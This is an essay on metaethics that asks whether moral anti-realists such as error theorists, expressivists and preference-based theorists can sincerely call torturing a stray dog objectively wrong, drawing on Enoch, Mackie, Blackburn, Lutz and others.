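# Can a moral anti-realist say that an action is objectively wrong?

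## What "objectively wrong" means and why anti-realists seem unable to say it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. It leaves which acts are wrong to first-order ethics, which covers topics such as theft, war and the treatment of animals. The central dispute in metaethics is between moral realists and moral anti-realists. Realists hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what any onlooker thinks or feels. Anti-realists deny this. Most anti-realists still make moral judgements in daily life, often forceful ones, but their critics say they are not entitled to judge an act *objectively* wrong.

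Suppose two people find a stray dog. One wants to torture it for fun. The other wants to look after it until its owner turns up, and she tells him that torturing it would be objectively wrong. Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, tells a version of this story to explain an argument by the book's author, the realist David Enoch, about when people may stand their ground in a dispute. Hardly anyone doubts which of the two is in the right, but philosophers dispute what the word "objectively" adds to the rescuer's claim and whether she could mean it if she were an anti-realist.

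### Four things "objectively" can mean

She might mean, first, that the act is wrong whatever anyone thinks about it. Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, defines an objective fact as one that holds whether or not observers believe in it, want it or value it. Because "objective" has so many other uses, Huemer then uses the term "observer-independent"; others write "stance-independent" or "response-independent". Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, tests for this by comparing the fact that top hats are out of fashion with the fact that smoking causes cancer. Top hats would be in fashion if everybody wore them and thought them smart, but smoking would cause cancer even if everybody thought it harmless. The rescuer presumably thinks the dog case is like the smoking case, so if the whole town enjoyed watching people torture strays, she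 would say that the whole town was wrong.

She might also mean that the act is wrong for everyone, even if the torturer comes from a different culture. This is a claim about whom a moral standard binds, and people often confuse it with observer-independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* separates the two with the example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties simply because the universe is that way. On this view, duties vary between groups but don't depend on any observer's opinion. A standard can also apply to everyone and still depend on an observer. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that what is right depends on how an all-knowing, disinterested and dispassionate observer would respond.

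Calling an act objectively wrong may also mean that its wrongness gives the torturer a reason to stop even if stopping serves nothing he wants. Philosophers call this a categorical reason, while a hypothetical reason is one a person has only because of something he wants. Whether a reason is categorical is a separate question from whether it depends on observers' attitudes. A thirsty man has a hypothetical reason to drink, whatever bystanders think of him. Suppose, on the other hand, that a cultural relativist thinks an act is wrong just because society disapproves of it, and that its wrongness is a reason against doing it. On that view, the torturer may have a reason to stop that depends on other people's attitudes but not on his own desires. Huemer lists being categorical and being observer-independent as separate conditions on the moral reasons realists believe in. But he also uses "objectively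 wrong" in a sense that includes the reason, so that if you know an act is objectively wrong, then by definition you have a reason to avoid it.

Finally, "objectively" can describe how someone reached a verdict. When we ask a referee or a scientist to be objective, we mean that they should keep their own interests and loyalties out of it. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, sets this sense aside with the example of someone measuring a square. The measurer's values might affect the measuring, but they don't affect whether the thing is a square. Conversely, a wine judge can be impartial about something that most people consider a matter of taste. So the rescuer could be unbiased about the dog even if there were no observer-independent fact for her to be right about.

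In ordinary speech she probably means several of these at once. The dispute over anti-realism is mostly about observer-independence, but categorical reasons become relevant again when the torturer asks why he should care.

### The dog's mind and the onlooker's

One confusion about mind-dependence makes anti-realism look either trivially true or absurd. Torturing the dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, in particular because it hurts. Pain is a state of mind, and if the dog had no mind, kicking it would be no worse than kicking a can. So the wrongness seems to depend on a mind.

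A realist can agree that the dog's pain depends on the dog's mind. But the pain does not depend on what the torturer, the rescuer or the town believes or feels about it. If they all became convinced that dogs feel nothing, the dog would hurt just as much. Sepielli describes the dog as a third party to the dispute, with very strong interests of its own. The dog's opinion does not settle the moral question.

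Almost every moral theory makes right and wrong depend on minds in some way. Utilitarians appeal to happiness and Kant to the will, so a definition of objectivity that excluded all such theories would leave almost no realists. Elizabeth Tropman proposes a definition that rules out less, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On her definition, a moral fact about an act is objective so long as it does not depend *only* on some agent's beliefs or attitudes about the act's moral status, or on some agent's feelings about the act. The dog has feelings about what is happening to it, but it might struggle and howl just as much while a vet set its broken leg, and the vet would be doing nothing wrong. The dog's aversion therefore helps determine whether an act is wrong, but does not determine it alone.

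Dependence on an observer need not involve anything mental, either. In Dasgupta's example, the salt on a dinner table is to the right of the pepper for one diner and to the left for the diner opposite. This depends on the observer's point of view, but only in the sense of where the observer is sitting.

The line is not always sharp. Firth called his own theory objectivist because it doesn't require the ideal observer to exist, but many people would now say it isn't objectivist. The philosopher Gideon Rosen went further and doubted that anyone could state the distinction in a way that mattered. His doubt has some force for theories that appeal to highly idealised judges, but much less in the case of the dog, where the question of whether the act would become acceptable if everyone came to approve of it is perfectly clear.

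### Four families of view

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin (2019), in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, divide moral realism into three theses. The first is that moral judgements are beliefs, with contents that can be true or false in a full-blooded sense. The second is that some of them are true. The third is that the attitudes or conventions of the people judging are not what makes them true. Moral realists accept all three theses, and denying any one of them gives a different kind of anti-realism.

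**Error theorists** agree with realists that moral claims purport to state observer-independent facts, but hold that none of these claims is true. J. L. Mackie gave the view its name in 1977. It is usually compared to atheism, since an atheist takes "God loves you" to be a real assertion but thinks nothing in the world makes it true. An error theorist therefore denies that torturing the dog is wrong. She is not condoning it, because she also denies that it is permissible, which is another moral claim.

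**Expressivists** hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude or a plan and does not describe a moral fact. In A. J. Ayer's early version from 1936, saying that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. If the rescuer were merely reporting that she disapproves, and the torturer that he doesn't, they could both be right and would have nothing to argue about. But if each is expressing a plan for what anyone is to do with a stray dog, the plans clash. Dasgupta points out that noting their different points of view doesn't dissolve this conflict, because the conflict consists in that difference.

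Most of the current debate concerns quasi-realism, a more ambitious kind of expressivism that Simon Blackburn developed and Allan Gibbard also pursues. Quasi-realists try to show that expressivists are entitled to use the language of moral truth, fact and objectivity. Their approach relies on minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim.

**Preference-based anti-realists** hold that moral claims are true or false, but only relative to someone's preferences, ends or standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher defends the crude form, on which "this is wrong" means "I disapprove of this". Serious forms are based on what a person would want if well informed and given time to reflect. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe a similar view, a form of constructivism on which an act is wrong if the speaker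 would subscribe to norms against it once her beliefs and values were coherent. If those norms make no exception for culture, she can truly say that hitting children is wrong wherever in the world you come from. Her standard then applies to everyone, but it still depends on someone's attitudes.

### The argument that anti-realists cannot say it

Put together, these definitions seem to leave an anti-realist rescuer with very little to say to the torturer.

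1. To call an act objectively wrong is to say that it is wrong whatever anyone's attitude to it.
2. According to moral anti-realism, nothing is wrong in that way.
3. A person may sincerely assert only what that person believes.

So an anti-realist cannot sincerely say that torturing the dog is objectively wrong.

4. To give someone a moral reason, as against pressing him, one has to be able to make that claim.

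So an anti-realist can only press the torturer to stop.

"Pressing" here means trying to influence someone, for instance by shaming or threatening him, without giving him anything that bears on what he ought to do. Enoch describes a milder kind of influence when he compares two disagreements. Arguing about whether milk chocolate is better than dark feels like stating a preference and perhaps trying to bring the other person's preferences closer to one's own, whereas arguing about global warming feels like trying to find a truth that doesn't depend on us. The worry in step 4 is that, for an anti-realist, every moral argument is really like the one about chocolate, an exchange of preferences and perhaps an attempt to change them.

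The first conclusion needs a small qualification. People often have inconsistent beliefs, and someone who calls herself an anti-realist might still sincerely believe that the torturer is objectively in the wrong. Enoch suspects that this is true of most self-declared relativists. The argument is about an anti-realist who has thought her position through and tries to speak consistently with it.

Realists can accept the whole argument, since both conclusions count only against their opponents. Error theorists accept at least the first conclusion, because they agree that moral talk aims at observer-independent truth. Enoch himself says that this aim doesn't prove that moral talk succeeds, since a Catholic's beliefs also aim at such truth and it doesn't follow that Catholicism is correct. It is less clear whether an error theorist must also accept the second conclusion. She could try to persuade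 the torturer by appealing to things he cares about, though she would not say that this gives him a moral reason.

Some error theorists are fictionalists, who propose to keep using moral sentences without asserting them, much as a storyteller uses sentences about unicorns. Schwarz, comparing this with quasi-realism, describes the fictionalist as someone disposed to utter sentences of a certain type without believing them true. A fictionalist accepts the rule in step 3, that one may sincerely assert only what one believes, but says it doesn't apply to her moral sentences because she isn't asserting them. This lets her keep using moral language, but it looks fragile in the dog case, because if the torturer asks whether she actually believes what she just said, she would honestly have to say no.

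Quasi-realists dispute step 2. Blackburn (1996), replying to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, agrees with him that calling the wrongness of genocide "objective" ordinarily means that genocide would have been wrong whatever people thought about it. Both consider this a moral claim, like "cruelty is wrong even when it's popular". To deny such a claim is to take a moral position, such as that torturing dogs would be fine if enough people liked the idea, and an expressivist can find that position as vile as anyone does. Berker (2020) lays out the reasoning in *Quasi-Dependence*. Blackburn treats "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as a claim within ethics, opposes the state of mind it expresses, and so rejects it. On this account, an expressivist has a theory of what people are doing when they judge acts wrong, and that theory doesn't commit her to denying that some acts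 are wrong whatever anyone's attitude.

This seems a fair reply to step 2. Expressivism is a view about moral judgement, and it takes a further argument to conclude that nothing is wrong independently of what anyone thinks. The standard objection, as Berker reports it, is that the claim that morality depends on our attitudes can be understood in two ways, as a claim made within morality or as a claim about morality from outside. Critics say that quasi-realists remain committed to the second claim even if they deny the first. Anti-realists also face the awkward question of what is left of their anti-realism once they can repeat everything the realist says.

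Preference-based anti-realists mostly accept the first conclusion, at least where "objectively" means observer-independently, but reject step 4. If the torturer has ends that count against what he is about to do, perhaps ends he would recognise after a little honest reflection, then pointing this out gives him a reason and does not bully him. However, this approach gives no such reason to a torturer who lacks such ends.

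A speaker in Blackburn's *an ethical dialogue* also criticizes step 4, but in a different way. The speaker argues that people facing moral choices weigh the considerations for and against and hope eventually to agree in light of them. The speaker then objects to the realist that Plato's hero leaves the cave, sees the sun, and comes back, as far as we are told, without "any extra ways of persuading other people of anything". Applied to the dog, this suggests that the rescuer's strongest points are the dog's agony and its pointlessness, which a realist and an anti-realist can both cite.

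### Six test sentences

The phrase "objectively wrong" combines many claims, so asking whether an anti-realist can say it tends to go in circles. It is easier to ask about six plainer sentences that the rescuer might want to say to the torturer.

1. "This is wrong."
2. "It is true that it is wrong."
3. "It would be wrong even if everyone approved."
4. "You have a reason to stop, whatever you want."
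5. "Even my deepest moral view might be mistaken."
6. "A fact that no attitude creates explains why it is wrong."

Error theorists already object to "this is wrong" if the speaker means to assert it. Anyone who accepts that assertion may be able to say "it is true that it is wrong" without taking on any further commitment. Blackburn says that "it is true that slavery is bad" should involve no more theory than "slavery is bad", and a minimalist about truth will agree. Ayer would not have, since he thought that moral utterances were not the kind of thing that could be true.

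"It would be wrong even if everyone approved" restates Enoch's what-if question as an assertion. Realists take it as a mark of their view, but Salinger (2023), in *Expressivism and moral independence*, gives an expressivist reading of a similar sentence. Saying that stealing would be wrong even if I didn't disapprove of it might express a refusal to make my disapproval conditional on my own sensibility. On this reading, the rescuer is unconditionally against torturing dogs, even in the imaginary case in which she has learned to enjoy it.

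The sentence about having a reason whatever you want tests for categorical reasons. It is a separate test because not everyone follows Huemer in including such reasons in the meaning of "objectively wrong". But without them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the torturer could in principle accept that his act is wrong and add that its wrongness doesn't matter to him.

The important word in the sentence about error is "deepest". Any metaethical theory can explain a shallow moral mistake. The rescuer might once have thought it fine to keep a dog chained up all day, and then noticed that this clashed with something she cared about more. It is much harder to explain how she could be mistaken in the moral belief she uses to correct all her others, unless there is an observer-independent fact that she has missed.

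The last sentence makes a different claim from the one about everyone approving, as Berker shows with an example adapted from Michael DePaul. Suppose that an act is required exactly when it maximises happiness. Then if the act did not maximise happiness, it would not be required, and if it were not required, it would not maximise happiness. Both conditionals are true, but the explanation runs in only one direction. The act is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. So a person could show that torturing the dog would still be wrong however public opinion changed, without having said what makes it wrong.

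The last sentence also has two readings, one easy for an anti-realist to accept and one hard. On the easy reading, the dog's agony explains why the act is wrong, and no onlooker's attitude creates the agony. Sepielli notes that expressivists can ultimately base their moral explanations on facts like this, just as realists do. On the hard reading, the wrongness is itself a fact that no attitude creates, and this fact helps explain other things. Salinger summarises James Dreier's proposal for telling realists from expressivists on this point, even when they agree on every moral sentence. The test is how each explains what it is for the rescuer to judge that torturing the dog is wrong. The realist has to mention wrongness in the explanation, while the expressivist mentions only the rescuer's attitude towards torturing the dog.

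## Realism and error theory

Realists and error theorists agree that the rescuer means to state an observer-independent fact, but disagree about whether any such fact exists. A realist therefore has to show both that we mean to state such facts when we make moral claims and that we sometimes succeed.

### Enoch's three tests

Enoch has three tests for what we aim at. One starts from a joke he borrows from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach for him is that he dislikes it, and he has forgotten to remove that dislike from the situation he is imagining. A woman might similarly say she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth was the centre of the universe, which is false. A man might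 say he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, which is wrong. Neither remark is funny. Enoch argues that the earth's orbit doesn't depend on us, so it makes sense to hold it fixed while imagining ourselves with different beliefs, and that we treat the wrongness of slavery in the same way. Nor would it be funny if the rescuer said she was glad her parents taught her to be kind to animals, since otherwise she might have joined in.

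Enoch's second test, the comparison between arguing about chocolate and arguing about global warming, also applies to someone deliberating alone. A person choosing a chocolate bar is asking what she likes. A person choosing between an ordinary car and a more expensive hybrid has to ask whether human activity warms the planet, which doesn't depend on her. Enoch thinks that someone wondering whether it would be wrong to have an abortion is much more like the car buyer. He admits that he can't settle this for anyone else, because the question is what deliberating feels like from the inside.

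The third test is the what-if question about top hats and smoking. Enoch applies it to sex discrimination, which he thinks would be just as wrong in a society where everybody accepted it. That is why we would want such a society to change and would fight for reform if we lived there.

All three results make sense if we discover moral truths that hold regardless of what we think and feel about them. That seems to be how morality strikes most people most of the time. However, some of our habits point the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we happily take an expert's word on plate tectonics but are uncomfortable with someone who adopts a moral view just because an expert holds it. An expressivist can also offer a different explanation of why the slavery remark isn't funny, that the man is unconditionally against slavery. So the tests count heavily against the idea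 that moral claims are like reports of taste, and rather less against subtler kinds of anti-realism.

### The appeal to appearances

Realists often defend the truth of some moral claims by appealing to how things seem. If I see a table, I'm entitled to believe there is a table unless I have reason to think I'm hallucinating. The same goes for beliefs that don't come from the senses. Most people who believe that a statement and its denial can't both be true believe it because it plainly seems so when they think about it. It also plainly seems that torturing a dog for fun is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. Realists conclude that we should believe this until someone produces a good argument against it, and that such an argument would need premises more certain than the wrongness of torture. They can accept that intuitions are sometimes mistaken, just as people who trust their eyes can accept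 that mirages exist.

The usual objection is that we can check the other appearances. I can check that a table is there by putting a cup on it or asking someone else whether they see it, and I can check that eight minus three is five by taking three apples from a bag of eight and counting the rest. No comparable check would show whether torture is wrong. Realists reply that every check relies on further appearances, and that no experiment could confirm the principle that we should trust only what we can check. I can't fault the logic of that reply, but the cases still differ. Sight, touch and other people's reports could easily have disagreed about the table, so their agreement is evidence that it's there. It is harder to find several independent ways to reach a moral conclusion, particularly if, as debunking arguments hold, evolution would have given us our moral convictions whether or not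 they were true.

People's intuitions also differ. Some anti-realists say it seems obvious to them that no goal is correct or incorrect apart from what somebody wants. Widespread intuitions can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people expect a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving. Nobody treats this expectation as evidence against Newton's laws of motion.

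Nearly everyone finds it obvious that torturing the dog is wrong. It is less obvious that its wrongness is observer-independent, and philosophers dispute this. Expressivists and preference-based anti-realists can accept the first claim and argue about the second. Error theorists have to reject both, so the appeal to appearances is a much bigger problem for them than for other anti-realists.

### What kind of fact wrongness would be

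Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think that moral facts are part of the natural world and that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* puts it, we can investigate them by broadly scientific methods. On a simple utilitarian version, being wrong is the same thing as causing avoidable suffering. The rescuer could then establish that the act is wrong by examining the dog. Such a fact is not mysterious, but it may lack the authority people expect of morality, since the torturer could agree that he is causing avoidable suffering and ask why that should bother him.

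Non-naturalists think that moral facts are their own kind of fact. G. E. Moore is the classic example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists Russ Shafer-Landau, Enoch and Derek Parfit among recent defenders. This view makes it easier to say that wrongness has authority over the torturer whatever he wants, but harder to say how wrongness is connected to everything else. If two people torture two dogs in exactly the same way, with the same motives and in the same circumstances, one act can't be wrong and the other fine. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. A utilitarian naturalist can explain it easily, because on that view wrongness is nothing over and above the suffering. If wrongness is a further kind of fact, it is puzzling that it can never vary on its own. Väyrynen (2016)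 presents this as a challenge to explain a necessary connection, and says that a theory without a good explanation is in one respect worse than its rivals. Mackie asked about the same connection in a passage quoted at the start of *Because* (2017). He wanted to know what in the world the "because" stands for when we say that causing pain just for fun is wrong *because* it is cruel.

"Relaxed" realists, most prominently T. M. Scanlon, think this demand rests on a mistake. They agree that there are objective moral truths and that these don't reduce to natural facts. But they think only moral reasoning could settle whether such truths hold, just as mathematical reasoning settles whether there is a largest prime number, and that nobody needs to find a place for wrongness in the universe as well. *Against Quietist Normative Realism* presses them to explain what distinguishes the correct normative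 system from other systems of rules. A dogfighting club, for instance, might have rules about what its members must do. A relaxed realist will give moral reasons for saying that these rules don't determine what anyone really ought to do, while the members will give reasons that follow from the rules. If relaxed realists can say nothing more, it is hard to see how their position differs from firmly taking one side. Non-naturalists can say more, but only because they accept the metaphysics that relaxed realists hoped to avoid.

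### Where error theory begins

Enoch concedes, with his comparison to Catholicism, that a set of beliefs can pass all three tests and still be false. The tests show what the world would have to be like for our moral beliefs to be true, but not whether it is like that.

Enoch concludes that if moral beliefs aim at observer-independent facts, then anyone who has moral beliefs is committed to there being such facts. So people who think both that torturing dogs is wrong and that nothing is objectively wrong will have to give up one of those beliefs. Enoch keeps the moral belief and thinks it would take a very strong argument to make him give it up.

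An error theorist thinks such arguments exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual case for error theory as having two steps. The first is a claim about our concepts, that moral talk commits us to the world being a certain way. The second is that the world isn't that way. Mackie took the first step by arguing that moral terms include a claim to what he called objective prescriptivity. In Kalf's example of this analysis, calling giving to the poor obligatory means describing it as having a property that is both objective and prescriptive. Roughly, the obligation would be a fact about the world, on a par with other facts, that also required something of us.

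J. L. Mackie thought it mattered a good deal whether objective values exist. R. M. Hare had argued that a world with objective values would be indistinguishable from one without them, since people would go on caring about the same things in both. Mackie answered that only the world with objective values contains something that "backs up and validates some of the subjective concern which people have". If he is right, the rescuer in a world without objective values could care about the dog just as much, but nothing would make her concern correct or the torturer's indifference incorrect.

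Mackie is closely associated with error theory, but *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not any kind of moral nihilist, despite his opening declaration that there are no objective values. The arguments below have the same force whichever reading is correct.

### Queerness and relativity

Mackie's better-known argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning utterly unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* points out that the second claim depends on the first, because we would need a special faculty only if the values were strange.

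Mackie illustrated the strangeness with two examples. Plato thought that grasping that something is good makes a person want to pursue it. If wrongness worked like that, the torturer would feel an urge to stop as soon as he understood that his act was wrong. This would be a remarkable property, but a realist needn't believe in it, since people seem able to know that they are doing wrong and carry on. The eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke thought instead that a situation can have a demand for a certain action built into it. The dog's agony would then require the torturer to stop whether or not he wanted to. According to the encyclopedia, this second example gives the more charitable interpretation of Mackie. It also matches his later statement that the reasons he found objectionable are those independent of the agent's desires or purposes.

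Mackie did not reject all talk of such reasons, though. He thought it natural to say that if a stranger is writhing in agony in front of me, I have a reason to help even if I don't want to. In his view, this is legitimate because of an institution, meaning a practice with rules that its members follow and enforce, such as chess or promising. So he could let the rescuer tell the torturer that the dog's pain gives him a reason to stop, in roughly the way that the rules of chess give a player in check a reason to move his king. But nobody is logically obliged to take part in an institution. Mackie denied that there are requirements outside all institutions which "simply are there, in the nature of things".

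One reply is that we already believe in plenty of strange things. The MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) notes on Mackie list number, identity, necessity and causation among morality's possible "companions in guilt". Enoch makes a similar point about knowledge: we don't discover mathematical truths by looking at them, yet few people conclude that there is no mathematical knowledge. So our lack of a moral sense organ can't be a sufficient objection to moral facts. But a realist still has to explain how moral knowledge works, and Enoch only hopes that a good general account of knowledge without observation will cover it.

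Another reply is that the first step is wrong, because moral talk was never committed to anything so strange. This dispute may have no answer. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, because nothing could meet all the conditions for being a genuine value. Loosely speaking, though, we might give the name to something that meets most of them, and Lewis thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was mainly "a matter of temperament". People who speak strictly end up as error theorists, but those who speak loosely can be preference-based anti-realists and still agree with them about what the world contains.

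Mackie also argued from relativity. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, and moral disagreements are unusually hard to resolve. In a passage quoted by Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, he says the hypothesis that codes "reflect ways of life" explains this variation better than the hypothesis that they are perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. His example is monogamy. It's much more likely that monogamy became established in one society and not in another, and that people came to approve of what they were used to, than that only one of the societies had access to the moral facts about marriage.

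Mackie's argument from disagreement is an inference to the best explanation, so realists can respond by offering a better one. Enoch suggests that people tend to accept moral views that suit their interests, which would explain why the poor tend to believe in the welfare state and the rich in property rights. He also warns that the argument may be self-defeating. Philosophers disagree about metaethics as stubbornly as anyone disagrees about morals, so if such disagreement showed that a subject had no objective truth, there would be no objective truth about whether Mackie was right.

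I think the monogamy example is persuasive, but it doesn't generalise well. Few people anywhere defend causing an animal agony purely for amusement, and people who defend cruel sports usually appeal to tradition, skill or the claim that animals barely suffer. Many realists would say that variation in customs hides agreement on basic principles of this kind. Mackie replied that people often condemn an act because of how it immediately strikes them, without applying any general principle. That's true of the dog case, but most people's immediate reactions to it agree. The argument from relativity gives us a reason to doubt moral claims about marriage, but we would need something more like the argument from queerness to doubt the rescuer's claim.

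### Are reasons for belief just as strange?

The most direct challenge to the argument from queerness concerns reasons for belief. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) sets out the two sides. Error theorists argue that moral realism is false because it requires categorical reasons and there are none. Their opponents reply that reasons for belief are categorical too. The torturer with the dog howling in front of him has a reason to believe that it is in pain, even if he would much prefer not to believe it. So if there are reasons for belief, there are categorical reasons, and the error theorists are wrong to deny that any exist.

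The error theorist's natural response is that reasons for belief do depend on a goal. The purpose of belief is to represent the world accurately, so "you should believe what the evidence supports" is short for "you should if you want to get things right". Morality, on this view, has no comparable built-in goal.

Realists can test this response with a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. One person therefore expects emeralds found after 2030 to be green, and another expects them to be grue, which means blue. Both want true beliefs and have extrapolated from the same evidence, so the goal of accuracy doesn't explain why the second person's expectation is unreasonable. Waiting to see the emeralds doesn't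 help either, because even if they turned out to be blue, it would still have been reasonable beforehand to expect green ones. So there seems to be a fact about which expectation is reasonable that doesn't come from anybody's goals.

An anti-realist can accept this consequence and say that "reasonable" is also relative to a standard, but one that human beings share so universally that it feels absolute. She can add that anyone who argues has to rely on standards of logic and evidence, whereas we can coherently imagine a community with a very different morality. The realist will answer that sharing a standard explains why we agree, but not why the person who expects blue emeralds is mistaken. I think the realist has the better argument here. Perhaps we can't argue without standards of evidence, but that shows only that we can't do without them, and Mackie could have said the same of an institution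 that nobody was able to leave. The anti-realist's position is still consistent. She has to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that someone who reasons bizarrely goes wrong only by our standards, but she already says this about the torturer.

Jonas Olson, an error theorist about morality, has tried to explain reasons for belief without appealing to anything categorical. He first suggested that they depend on a person's desires or on the norms of a role or activity, and later that they come from the function of belief, which is to help us find our way about the world by carrying largely correct information. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* objects to the first suggestion on the grounds that even desire-based reasons contain something irreducible. Suppose you want to pass tomorrow's logic exam, and so have a reason to read the textbook tonight. If this reason consists only of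 your desire and the fact that reading would help, then when you watch television instead, you either didn't want to pass, wanted something else more, or didn't realise that reading would help. None of these is a failure of rationality, so practical irrationality would be impossible. This argument is a bit quick, because people sometimes want one thing more on reflection, know how to get it, and do something else, and Olson can describe that without appealing to an irreducible relation. But he can't say that they are violating a requirement that holds whatever they want.

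The paper's objection to Olson's later suggestion is more damaging. If the function of belief is enough to give us reasons for belief, then the function of morality might be enough to give us moral reasons. The naturalist David Copp has proposed something like this, arguing that moral norms are those that help people cope with the problems of living together. An error theorist who accepts that function can give us reasons for belief needs to explain why it can't give us moral reasons.

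Christopher Cowie accepts that reasons for belief are as strange as moral reasons, but thinks we have to believe in reasons for belief anyway because denying them would be self-defeating. He compares this with believing in numbers because science can't do without them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* replies with a story about Alice, who rejects ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. When science shows that there are ghosts, she accepts them but still rejects ghouls for being spooky. She can't consistently do that, since she now believes in something spooky. In the same way, someone who accepts categorical reasons for belief can't reject moral reasons merely for being categorical. This seems correct, but Alice might still reject ghouls for lack of evidence. A moral error theorist can likewise retreat from the claim that moral reasons are impossible to the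 claim that we have no need to believe in them. That is a more modest error theory, and the realist's appeal to appearances has a better chance against it.

Bart Streumer, whose response is the most radical, accepts the parity and concludes that there are no reasons of any kind. On his view, even the dog's howling gives nobody a reason to believe it is in pain. Most people will be more confident that this is false than they are of any philosophical premise, and will think the argument must contain a mistake even if they can't find it, as people do with Zeno's proofs that nothing moves. Streumer replies that nobody can believe his theory, because anyone who understood it would know that it implied there was no reason to believe it, and one can't believe something while thinking there is no reason to. If he is right, our inability to believe the theory is what the theory predicts, and not evidence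 against it. His critics answer that thinking there is no reason for a belief prevents us from holding it only in a special sense of "believe", since a student whose professor has convinced her that she has no reason for any of her beliefs will still believe that she's sitting in a classroom.

The parity argument makes error theory harder to accept, because a person who thinks categorical reasons are too strange to exist will struggle to confine her doubts to morality. The argument doesn't refute error theory, as *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* acknowledges.

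### What an error theorist can say to the torturer

If the rescuer is convinced by Mackie, what should she say when she finds someone torturing a dog? Lutz (2014), in *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, raises this question with a character called Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, says, "God, this is awful! Isn't that right, Errol?" The "should" here has to be practical, about what would serve the goals that error theorists share with other people, such as having true beliefs and getting on with friends. Otherwise an error theorist couldn't accept any answer.

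Abolitionists, such as Richard Garner, think that we should stop making moral judgements, much as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston, the substance they once thought was released in burning. An abolitionist can tell the torturer that she hates what he's doing, that the dog is terrified, and that she'll call the police, but not that what he's doing is wrong. Lutz thinks abolitionism has serious drawbacks. Errol's silence would be awkward, his friendship might suffer, and people who give up moral thinking lose a useful check on their own behaviour. Giving up moral thinking may also be psychologically impossible. I doubt that the rescuer loses much when she talks to the torturer, because the facts about the dog are probably more likely to move him than the word "wrong". She would find it harder to answer a child who was watching and asked whether the man was being bad.

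Richard Joyce, a fictionalist, compares someone who uses moral language without asserting it to a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast who walks around London pointing out where Holmes saw Moriarty. He thinks accepting the fiction that stealing is wrong will help us resist the temptation to steal. Lutz objects that even the keenest enthusiast doesn't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes of danger. If the rescuer knows the wrongness is fictional, it's unclear why it should lead her to confront a violent man. If it does, she seems to be deceiving herself. She might confront him because she cares about the dog, but then the fiction isn't what motivates her. Lutz adds that people's opposition to cruelty is often central to who they are, and that treating it as a kind of make-believe doesn't take it seriously enough.

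Olson proposes conservationism, the view that error theorists should go on having moral beliefs in daily life and attend to their error theory only in places like the seminar room. The rescuer could then be sincere, because she would believe that the torturer is doing wrong when she tells him so. But she would also believe, at the back of her mind, that nothing is wrong. Olson thinks this is possible, and compares it with knowing that a politician is a liar but believing her while she's speaking. Lutz answers that this is changing one's mind twice, and that actually holding both beliefs at once would be irrational. The torturer could also easily disrupt the arrangement by asking the rescuer whether she thinks there are moral facts, which would turn her attention back to her error theory.

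Lutz prefers to replace moral beliefs with similar ones that an error theorist can accept. In his main example, Errol replaces the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that he disapproves of murder. He continues to say "murder is wrong", but uses it to convey his disapproval. Svoboda, in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, similarly proposes replacing moral beliefs with attitudes, which can't be false. The obvious worry is that this is deceptive, because other people will take the words in their usual sense. Lutz compares Errol to someone on a scavenger hunt for shapes with four equal sides, who calls a rhombus a square because his partner has never grasped what a rhombus is. They both get what they're looking for. That seems fair enough for Errol and Rachel, who want to share their horror at a murderer. It is less fair in a dispute with the torturer,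 because he doesn't share the rescuer's disapproval, and her words may get their force from the part of their usual meaning that she has privately dropped.

If the torturer asks her what she means, I think it would be most honest for her to tell him and then go back to talking about the dog. She would then be an abolitionist for the rest of the conversation.

### The test sentences

Realists of every kind can say "this is wrong", "it is true that it is wrong" and "it would be wrong even if everyone approved". An error theorist can't assert any of these. She thinks "this is not wrong" is true, but saying so to a torturer would be badly misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary conversation the sentence suggests that the act is permissible. She can still say that everyone's approval wouldn't make the act permissible, because she thinks nothing would.

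Realists disagree about whether to tell a torturer, "You have a reason to stop, whatever you want." Non-naturalists and relaxed realists generally accept this sentence, but a naturalist who identifies wrongness with causing avoidable suffering may think that the torturer's reasons depend on what he cares about. An error theorist like Mackie can accept the sentence only as a remark made within an institution. Error theorists can still point out reasons that depend on what the torturer wants, unless they agree with Streumer that there are no reasons at all.

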